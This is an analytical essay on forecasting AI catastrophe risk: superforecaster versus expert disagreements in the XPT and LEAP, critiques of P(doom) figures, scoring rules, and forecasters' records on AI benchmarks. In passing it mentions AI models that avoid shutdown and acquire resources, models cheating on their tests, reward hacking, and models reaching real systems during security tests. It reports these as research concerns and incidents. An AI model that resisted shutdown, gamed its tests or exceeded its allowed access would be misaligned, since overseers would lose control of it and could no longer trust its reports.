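These are medians, so the rows do not add up exactly. The two groups were almost equally worried about the risk over a thousand years. Much of their dispute is about speed and whether a disaster would kill everyone. Several sceptics considered their own estimates alarmingly high.

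### Why so little moved

The participants proposed about 250 "cruxes", events by 2030 that might change their estimates, and made forecasts on the most promising. The crux that would most reduce disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. For one typical pair, with estimates of 0.2% and 22.9%, learning the answer would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point on average. Most of this narrowing would come from the more worried person lowering their estimate slightly if METR found nothing.

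Some of this is arithmetic. A consistent person's estimate today equals the average of the estimates they might hold later:

P(U) = P(C)·P(U | C) + P(not C)·P(U | not C)

- U is an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.
- C is the event that might change the person's mind.

Someone who puts the probability of U at 0.1% can therefore expect at most a 10% chance that their estimate will later rise to 1%. The median sceptic would have raised their estimate tenfold, to 1%, after an alarming finding from METR, but thought that finding had only a 1% chance of occurring.

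The groups also trusted different people. The worried group would have lowered its median to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers had halved their own estimates, but the median sceptic wouldn't have changed their estimate. Sceptics would have learned most from other superforecasters becoming worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think each side treated a change of mind among people it trusted as a sign of good new evidence.

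The participants disagreed because they started from different assumptions. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but sceptics thought it extraordinary that AI would kill everyone, while the worried group thought it extraordinary that people would survive alongside something much smarter. A sceptic would therefore list everything that had to go wrong for AI to kill everyone, while a worried participant would list everything that had to go right for people to survive. In an invented example, a sceptic who lists six steps, each 30% likely if the earlier ones happen, gets a risk of 0.07%, while a worried participant who lists three steps, each 90% likely, gets a risk of 27%. Two people can both reason carefully and still reach estimates that differ by a factor of hundreds.

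Participants may also have been poor judges of what would change their minds. In a ten-minute forecast, the median worried participant said that two deadly AI incidents of growing size before 2030 would raise their estimate to 37%. When they spent about an hour on a nearly identical question, the median answer was 17%, below their starting estimate. A crux that looked weak in 2023 could therefore matter more or less than it seemed to once the event happens.

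### Which past cases count?

The outside view needs a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and there is no agreed class for advanced AI. If AI is one more hazard for humans, who have survived about 3,000 centuries, a common formula for events that have never happened, 1/(number of trials + 2), gives an extinction risk of about 0.03% per century. If AI is more like the arrival of a cleverer species, a better comparison may be the large mammals of North America. Roughly 70% of their genera died out after people arrived, though a changing climate may have contributed.

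A weight of 29% on the second comparison, with the rest on the first, gives a risk of about 20%, while a weight of one in 800 on the second gives about 0.12%. These two risks were the groups' final medians. Forecasting skill might help a person choose the weight, but no tournament has scored anyone on a choice like this.

Defenders of the outside view answer that specialists can't escape the problem by reasoning from theory. Long arguments about unprecedented events, whose steps haven't been tested, are also a reference class, and they have often been wrong. This is a fair reason to discount a confident prediction of doom, but a weaker reason to go as low as 0.1%, since someone unsure which comparison applies should hesitate to rely almost entirely on one.

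### Does the record carry over?

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that stayed open for an average of 214 days. Rosenberg and colleagues write that there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over many decades. Advocates of generalists can point to Tetlock's earlier study. According to CXO Advisory, people in that study who did better on short-range questions also did better on long-range questions and on questions outside their own fields. Advocates can add that specialists have no long-range record on AI either, so the superforecasters' partial record is a reason to prefer them.

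A later study weakens this reply. Tetlock and colleagues went back to forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists had beaten generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Knowledge of a subject can therefore help over decades, at least on some topics. The XPT's own record does not favor either side so far, because participants' accuracy on questions resolved by 2025 had no correlation with their beliefs about existential risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

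### Who volunteered

Selection probably raised the experts' risk estimates. Concern about AI is common in the effective altruism movement, and about 42% of the XPT's experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded the 2023 project, recommended many of its worried participants. The participants in these studies are not a representative sample of AI researchers.

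Advocates of generalists are right to discount the experts' figures for this reason. But that doesn't make the superforecasters' figures correct, and selection may have affected those too. In most years, most governments survive and most potential wars don't start, so a tournament on such questions may favor people who expect little change. That expectation works well for ordinary politics but could lead them to underestimate the risk if AI breaks the pattern.

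Not all proven forecasters give low estimates. Several of the worried participants in 2023 had strong public records on short-range questions, and Samotsvety, a small group with excellent results in forecasting competitions, has given a higher estimate of the risk from AI than the average superforecaster. A government that relied on track records would still have to choose between forecasters with good records who disagree.

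## The case that no one's probabilities are good enough to use

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment research team at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Such odds had by then become an urgent question for lawmakers and investors, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* reports that the British politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for a new multinational treaty on AI. A typical superforecaster would have given a far lower figure than Hubinger's.

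Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on anyone's estimates of this risk. They accept that people can give probabilities for unique events, and they do not object to using forecasts in research or in a company's own decisions. But they argue that a government has to justify a restriction to the people it burdens. If it banned companies from publishing the weights of their models, those companies could fairly ask where a figure like 10% came from.

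A forecaster could justify a probability by counting similar past cases, by calculating from a theory, or by asking people to trust her judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three justifications fail for AI.

### Counting, calculating and guessing

Car insurers base their estimates on past accidents, and those estimates might shift by 20% depending on which drivers they compare, which is accurate enough for setting prices. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no agreed set of past cases, so their estimates can shift by a factor of a hundred or more depending on which cases they choose. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the usual comparisons, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, don't help resolve the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

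Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have data and a theory. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain. Even if their estimates are right, they only help predict when such a system might arrive.

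Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a newer project that somewhat resembles the asteroid method. In the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, AI forecasters estimate the chance of losses of many sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of humanity. People can check the forecasts of smaller losses, and Harford thinks they might reveal something about the larger risks. This would require small and large disasters to have similar causes. A large asteroid obeys the same physics as a small one, but an AI system that escapes its owners' control may have little in common with one that crashes a payment network.

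That leaves personal judgment. In the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while the superforecasters' ran from almost zero to 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor found speculation rather than quantitative models in the reasons participants gave. One idea was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. They conclude that the forecasters had no special knowledge to make their hunches more credible than anyone else's.

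This goes too far when applied to technical experts, who knew why models would cheat on their tests before most people had heard of the problem. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has a method for turning that knowledge into a probability of extinction. Averaging many guesses doesn't solve this, since the guessers may share a bias. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that participants in later tournaments who earn money by predicting one another's answers could simply aim for the XPT's published medians. Estimates might then converge without anyone learning anything about AI.

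### Why scores barely register small probabilities

A forecaster with a good record might say that people should trust her even if she can't explain her number. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance and another gives it 0.01%. The table shows their Brier scores and logarithmic penalties, which are minus the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Lower is better on both measures.

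| Forecast | Brier, no disaster | Brier, disaster | Logarithmic, no disaster | Logarithmic, disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0101 | 4.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 9.2 |

If the disaster does not happen, the two forecasts' Brier scores differ by only about 0.0001, although one forecast is a hundred times the other. A slightly better guess about an election would outweigh that difference, so the forecaster with the better overall record could be the one who greatly exaggerates rare dangers.

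Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%. They answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. They would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or a trillion under the Brier score, for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better score.

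Those figures are so large partly because the forecasters answer different questions, which adds a lot of luck to the comparison. If both answered the same questions, a rough calculation suggests that about 100,000 would be enough under the Brier score. For someone who looked only at the forecasts of 1%, about 300 independent chances without a disaster would be enough to reject that figure, as with the quiet years. So Narayanan and Kapoor exaggerate when they call the error undetectable. But this check needs hundreds of possible rare events, and human extinction can happen at most once. A forecaster who proved accurate about earthquakes and bank failures would still have to persuade people that her skill carried over to AI.

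An error that hardly changes a forecaster's score can greatly affect policy. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, while a 0.01% chance amounts to 800,000. A government that multiplied an unsupported probability by billions of lives could justify almost any measure, including a halt to AI development. If it also counted everyone who might be born in the future, even a minute probability would be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any cost.

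Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that officials interpret the numbers as forecasters intend. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the risk of doom at only 15%. They thought that figure was about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist.

### From criticizing numbers to planning without them

Narayanan and Kapoor restated the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and added that the effects of policies are as uncertain as the risk. Sometimes it is unclear even whether a policy would raise or lower the risk. For example, restricting powerful models to a few companies might keep them from terrorists, but it would also make a leak or a shared flaw more damaging.

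They called catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. Their example was the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the question. By contrast, they think a 10% chance of nuclear war mostly reflects events that nobody can know in advance. A speculative risk can still deserve urgent attention, since a 2% chance of an impact is a good reason to keep measuring.

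For AI, they recommend measures that would help whether the risk is high or low, such as better defenses for hospitals and power grids, reports of AI incidents, legal protection for whistleblowers, and more technical staff in government. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warn policymakers against "the false comfort of prediction". Their example is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay on what 2026 would look like, which was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society.

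Kokotajlo later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent. In November 2025 he and two of his co-authors published a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Kokotajlo and his co-authors gave median dates from 2030 to 2035 for AI that could do virtually everything people can do, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Without needing a shared probability of catastrophe, all five agreed that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, keep current systems from controlling critical infrastructure on their own, and have independent auditors examine the most advanced models.

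Kapoor and Narayanan have not ruled out stronger measures. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they write that precaution is sometimes warranted but needs more justification when it restricts people who have done no harm or bypasses normal lawmaking. They have also become clearer about what might prove them wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says their framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were founding a nonprofit whose work would include measuring progress toward such self-improvement and giving early warning of its effects (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026).

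### Every policy rests on a guess

Katja Grace, who has led ESPAI since 2016, replies to this kind of criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey's methods. She argues that officials cannot avoid guessing about the future, because any decision to regulate a technology or rush it into use depends on a guess about how large the benefits and harms will be. She thinks that when there are no good models, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

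Grace is right that leaving out the number does not remove the guess. Narayanan and Kapoor made such a guess in 2024, when they wrote that restrictions on AI development were likely to increase existential risk. A reader commented on the essay that if the forecasts were so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor could hardly be confident about that either. But Grace's argument doesn't show that researchers guess better than officials do. The disadvantage of leaving a guess unstated is that nobody can examine it or hold anyone to it later.

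Grace's other argument is harder to reject. Thousands of AI researchers have given answers that contradict the common claim that nobody in the field worries about existential risk, with a median of at least 5% for human extinction or something similarly bad. Even if these estimates are inaccurate, they are evidence of what researchers believe. They don't show that the danger is real, and Grace herself describes them as rough estimates and a reason to investigate urgently more than to act on the exact numbers.

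### What a range or a comparison can settle

Another reader of the 2024 essay pointed out that a single probability of doom isn't what a policymaker needs anyway. The value of a policy depends on how much it changes the risk:

benefit = [P(disaster without the policy) − P(disaster with it)] × loss

Hubinger's figure doesn't give either probability, because it presumably assumes some mixture of precautions and mistakes that he did not spell out.

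A rough range of probabilities is still enough to make some decisions. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion and its probability is somewhere between 0.1% and 10%. An auditing program that costs $1 billion and removes a fifth of the risk would be worth between $2 billion and $200 billion, which is more than it costs anywhere in the range. A restriction that costs $100 billion and removes half the risk would be worth between $5 billion and $500 billion, so officials would need a narrower range to decide whether to adopt it. They would also have to guess how much risk each measure removes, but the audits could still be worth their cost if that guess were fairly far off.

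In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argues for showing the whole spread of possible risks because averages are misleading when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. For instance, someone might think there are nine chances in ten that the risk is 0.01% and one in ten that it is 10%. The average is about 1%, which is far from both. A government that saw the spread would know that it is worth paying for research to find out which figure is right. But if it had to act first, it would still need the average to compare costs and benefits.

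Officials can also study the damage separately from its probability. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. An insurer could estimate what a week-long power grid failure would cost without knowing how likely an AI system is to cause one.

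An article in Lawfare treats the lack of good numbers as a reason to regulate now. It recommends a "maximin" strategy, choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Officials could do this without multiplying by a doubtful probability, but they would still need judgment. They must first decide which dangers are plausible enough to count, or they would have to prepare for every imaginable catastrophe, including alien invasions. The article does this partly by citing the opinion of most AI experts. Officials would also have to know which policy's worst outcome is worse, and the two sides disagree about that.

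Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism therefore most weakens the case for an expensive restriction when that case depends on the risk being 10% rather than 0.1%. It does little to weaken an engineer's explanation of how a particular kind of training could produce a dangerous system, because others can test the explanation even if she gives no probability. Narayanan and Kapoor give such a warning themselves in *AI as Normal Technology*. They write that training an agent to pursue one objective over a long period is especially likely to cause misalignment, and cite the boat that circled a lagoon for points. They expect agents trained this way to be more useless than dangerous in the real world, but that is a separate judgment about severity.

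### Are low estimates any better supported?

Someone who puts the risk at 0.001% has no better set of past cases than Hubinger, no better theory, and no record of scored forecasts on similar events, so the argument against using Hubinger's estimate applies equally to theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless concentrate on reasons estimates might be too high. For example, people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and some people in AI safety may state a high figure to show commitment to the cause.

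They also argue that scoring encourages high estimates. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so someone unsure of a small probability has a reason to round up. This may affect forecasts of ordinary rare events, but it is a weak explanation for high estimates of extinction, since nobody would be left to apply the penalty. The XPT also used other methods to pay participants for their forecasts about 2100.

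In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor say they find less persuasive the reasons why estimates might be too low, and that they leave them out because people were using high estimates to argue for limits on freedom. The political principle that whoever wants to restrict others has to make the case is reasonable, but it gives no reason to believe that the risk is low.

Their own confidence is open to the same objection. In the 2025 guide, they wrote that keeping AI under control without solving alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". This is a low estimate, but it is harder to score than a number because it is expressed in words. The four incidents in which Anthropic's models reached real systems during security tests suggest that organizations can get even basic precautions wrong, though they don't show that control is impossible.

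Allowing a technology can also impose risks on people who never agreed to them. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. If it defends the release by calling the chance of catastrophe negligible, it owes the public the same explanation that Narayanan and Kapoor demand from those who would stop the release.

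## Who has predicted AI progress best

Forecasts of how well AI models will do on an exam by a given year can be checked, unlike forecasts of human extinction. Over the several years of such forecasts that can now be checked, technical experts have usually been more accurate than superforecasters, although both groups mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

### The first scores from the 2022 tournament

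The XPT had 172 questions, 38 of which had known answers by mid-2025. These covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Three of the AI questions were about tests of language models: MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. For each of these four questions, the Forecasting Research Institute calculated the probability each group had given to the actual outcome.

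| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

The Olympiad forecasts look nearly equal under the Brier score:

- domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84
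- superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95

Both groups' forecasts were far from 1, and the Brier score measures only that distance. The logarithmic penalty depends on ratios, and the experts gave the outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so it separates the groups more clearly, at 2.45 for the experts and 3.77 for the superforecasters. A dollar bet on the gold medal would have returned about $12 at the experts' odds and about $43 at the superforecasters' odds. Still, both forecasts were below 10%, so neither group deserves much credit.

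Together, the four results in the table favor the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, so if the results were independent, someone who had trusted both groups equally should now consider the experts' view about 65 times as credible. The evidence is much weaker than that because all four results depended on language models improving faster than most people expected, which makes them closer to one or two pieces of evidence than to four.

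Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off than the superforecasters. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. A general tendency to expect fast technical change would explain why the experts did better on AI and worse on climate technology. But the tournament recruited specialists in several fields, so the experts who did well on AI may not be the ones who did badly on climate.

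Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of participants. This fits Tetlock's earlier finding that knowledge helps forecasters a lot at first, then much less as they gain more.

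Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still did not clearly beat continuing the trend. Predicting no change did well on average but would have been a terrible strategy on the AI tests, and AI is the subject on which a government most needs a forecast.

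*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* summarizes forecasting contests that Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, ran from 2021 to 2023. In the first, professional forecasters expected the best model's score on MATH to rise from about 7% to about 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, though by less. The XPT ran until October 2022, so its participants had time to learn of these results before finalizing their forecasts, but they still underestimated AI progress.

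### What LEAP's panel expected

LEAP began in 2025, when these errors were well known. One of its questions uses a benchmark from METR, which gives AI models software tasks and records how long skilled people need for each. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when a survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours.

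On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. To match the experts' forecast, the record then had to rise only 18 minutes in more than seven months. One panelist, the writer Benjamin Todd, had predicted six hours. In October, he judged that his forecast was on track in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

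The panel also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on its hardest section to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

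The size of that error depends on only 15 problems. As a reader pointed out, earlier leading models had each solved one of them, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that solves a fifth of such problems on average would get five or more right about 16% of the time. The score was a real surprise to the panel, but it would be rash to conclude that models had made five years of progress in a month.

Superforecasters seem to have revised their views more than experts did. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked participants to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, but barely changed for the public.

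By spring 2026 the median superforecaster expected slightly faster progress than the median expert on two other questions. Superforecasters expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours in 2028, and experts expected it in 2030. Both groups gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. The term was defined roughly as AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals at almost all of their non-physical work. If the panel did agree by then, superforecasters expected this to happen in 2047 and experts in 2050. Superforecasters' poor early record on AI is therefore a weaker reason to discount their current forecasts of progress than it was to discount their forecasts from 2022.

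One LEAP question cannot be scored as a probability. The panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and predicted what share of panelists would choose each as the best match in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented the average answer for the rapid scenario as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The pseudonymous blogger titotal objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability, and the institute corrected its wording in *Introducing LEAP* and in its white paper.

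Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will advance so far that every panelist chooses "rapid", and a 40% chance that none will, could answer 100%, the most likely share, or 60%, the average. Someone else might be certain that 23% will choose "rapid" and give that answer without considering anything unlikely. The forecasts of benchmark scores do not have this problem, so titotal's criticism does not weaken the evidence that the panel underestimated the pace of AI progress.

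### Mathematics, where most people missed by decades

The researchers who answered the ESPAI survey made the largest error. In December 2024 the survey asked more than 1,000 people who had published at leading conferences when AI would solve an important unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. A foundation chose the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that, AI seems to have solved the one about the equations that describe how fluids flow. By October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

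Other groups did better, although they were answering different questions. Murphy and colleagues found that LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The experts disagreed widely, with some near 30% and others near 81%. Volunteers on the forecasting site Metaculus came far closer than a thousand researchers had, although there were only 17 of them. In *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), their median date was December 2035, and they gave about a one-in-four chance that it would happen before 2030. Their question was stricter, because the AI had to work independently and a journal had to publish the proof.

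In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthroughs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticizing AI hype, called the prediction "pure fantasy". Todd himself had given the breakthroughs only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Schmidt's success does not show that he has a reliable method, because when many people make bold predictions, someone is likely to be right.

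The people who expected a long wait had a sensible reason. Some LEAP participants argued that a gifted school student can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon using known techniques, while a mathematician can spend a career on a Millennium problem. Todd likewise expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. They were right that the two kinds of problem differ, but they only knew how hard the step was for mathematicians. Nobody had measured how hard it would be for an AI. Many arguments from mechanism have this weakness, because people can know that an obstacle exists without knowing how long it will last.

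ESPAI's dates have also changed sharply between surveys, which is another reason to be cautious about them. In the 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before. Some of the change may come from a larger and different sample, since AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues instead of two. If the sample doesn't explain the change, one of the two dates was badly wrong, because a year's news should not usually move a good forecast by 13 years.

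The same researchers gave 2116 as the date by which AI could take over every occupation, 69 years later than their date for machines doing every task better than humans. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be about the same. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the occupations date was also 48 years earlier than in the previous survey. Knowledge of machine learning apparently did not give researchers a stable view of when these events would come, and their answers depended a lot on how the survey described them.

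### A threshold in biology

The Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts and superforecasters how AI might change the risk of a man-made epidemic, and published the results in July 2025 as *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*. One question was when AI would match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median expert expected this by 2030, but a model had already done it in early 2025.

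The error was serious because the experts thought this ability would make an epidemic more likely. They put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models reached the threshold. By their own estimates, the higher figure applied years sooner than they expected. They may well have understood how an epidemic could start, but their knowledge of AI was out of date. A biologist with no special interest in language models would have had little reason to notice.

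Forecasters with more interest in AI made a similar mistake. In a survey for 2025 by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high. OpenAI did so within the year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the forecasters' reasons. Many had argued that models would struggle to invent truly new weapons. They were right about that, but they neglected an easier way to meet OpenAI's definition of high risk, which was for a model to give people with basic training real help in making a known threat.

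### Forecasters who came close

The AI Digest's 421 forecasters predicted benchmark results well. They were mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter. About three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience with AI, but most of those had five years or less. They were unusually convinced that AI would advance quickly. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

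| Test | Score at the start | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research, where 1 is an expert's result | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |

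They were almost exactly right on the first two, too high on software faults and too low on the last two. Some had help from news around the time of the survey that OpenAI's o3 model had raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Even so, the forecast was good. Todd joined LEAP in August 2025, several months after most of the 421 had answered, and predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but his figure was still below what the AI Digest's forecasters had expected a year earlier.

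Cybench was the only benchmark the forecasters missed by a wide margin. Epoch AI offers two explanations, based on the few dozen people who gave reasons. Some thought the test sounded hard and did not extrapolate from recent scores. Others expected companies to withhold high scores to avoid drawing attention to how well their models could attack computers. The second argument is about how companies behave under scrutiny, and there is no reason to expect a young machine learning engineer to be good at judging that.

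The half of forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the half who expected them later, and if anything slightly less. The first half made more aggressive predictions about particular scores. Both halves followed AI closely, which may have mattered more than their view of its future.

Todd compared forecasters over the 18 months to October 2026 and reached a similar ranking. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. According to Todd, when they predicted an event within six months, it would have been a good forecast to expect it in six to 18 months. Company leaders see their own models months before the public does, so their record may not reflect better judgment. Todd's ranking is also less systematic than the XPT's, because he chose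 which forecasts to compare and many of the leaders' predictions were imprecise.

His timing also exaggerates how slow forecasters were. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 2030 as the median date for each of 100 events, so that half happen earlier and half later. A critic who checks in 2026 will find only events that came early, so the forecaster will look too slow. The events she predicted too early can't be identified until 2030 has passed. Similarly, a forecast of the year-end record score can be proved too low in July, but it can't be proved too high until the year ends.

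The main finding holds despite this bias, because the XPT's and Epoch's results include many questions whose dates have passed, and most errors on AI there were in the same direction too. One cause is expecting steady increases when growth is exponential. If a score doubles every period, it might go from 2% to 4%, 8%, 16% and then 32%. Someone who saw it rise from 2% to 4% and added two points each time would expect it to end at 10%. Todd admits he made a version of this mistake. He also placed his forecasts about halfway between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024. That is prudent when nobody knows whether a change will last, but the faster trend continued.

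Forecasts of AI revenue were also too low. The AI Digest's forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to earn a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the companies were earning $30.4 billion. The forecasters' starting figure was partly out of date, but even if they had tripled the correct figure of $6.4 billion, the fastest growth that many of them assumed, they would have reached only $19.2 billion. Later, superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic alone would reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two passed $100 billion in July. In the scenario *AI 2027*, often dismissed as wildly optimistic about technology, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year that month.

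Not everything came sooner than expected. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would have little visible effect on total output or employment by now. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in AI companies' revenue by the end of 2026 may be too high. The AI Digest's forecasters predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. The people who predicted benchmark scores well were less reliable at predicting how society would respond.

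### Does accuracy about progress carry over to risk?

Experts were less wrong than superforecasters about AI progress in 2022, and they also thought AI was more dangerous. Their greater accuracy about progress is a reason to move somewhat toward their view of the danger, because faster progress raises most people's estimates of the danger.

The LEAP figures from 2026 suggest that someone who accepted the median expert's forecasts would multiply their estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 by five if they went from being certain of slow progress to being certain of rapid progress. That is less than the eightfold gap in estimates of extinction risk in the XPT, and far less than the gap in the 2023 adversarial collaboration. Both sides in that collaboration already expected powerful AI by 2100, so being right about progress could not settle their disagreement.

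The Forecasting Research Institute compared each XPT participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with that person's estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute also divided participants into four groups by accuracy, and the more accurate groups were not consistently more or less worried about long-term risk.

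People could easily read too much into this. The study correlated accuracy with how high someone's risk estimate was, and nobody knows how close any of those estimates is to the truth. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the right estimate for some risk is 3%:

- Four accurate forecasters say 2%, 3%, 3% and 4%.
- Four inaccurate forecasters say 0%, 1%, 5% and 6%.

Both groups average 3%, so accuracy doesn't correlate with the level of the estimates. But the accurate forecasters are off by half a percentage point on average, and the inaccurate ones by two and a half. The XPT's result therefore doesn't show whether forecasting skill carries over to long-term risk. It shows only that the best short-range forecasters didn't clearly favor one side, so outsiders can't simply follow them.

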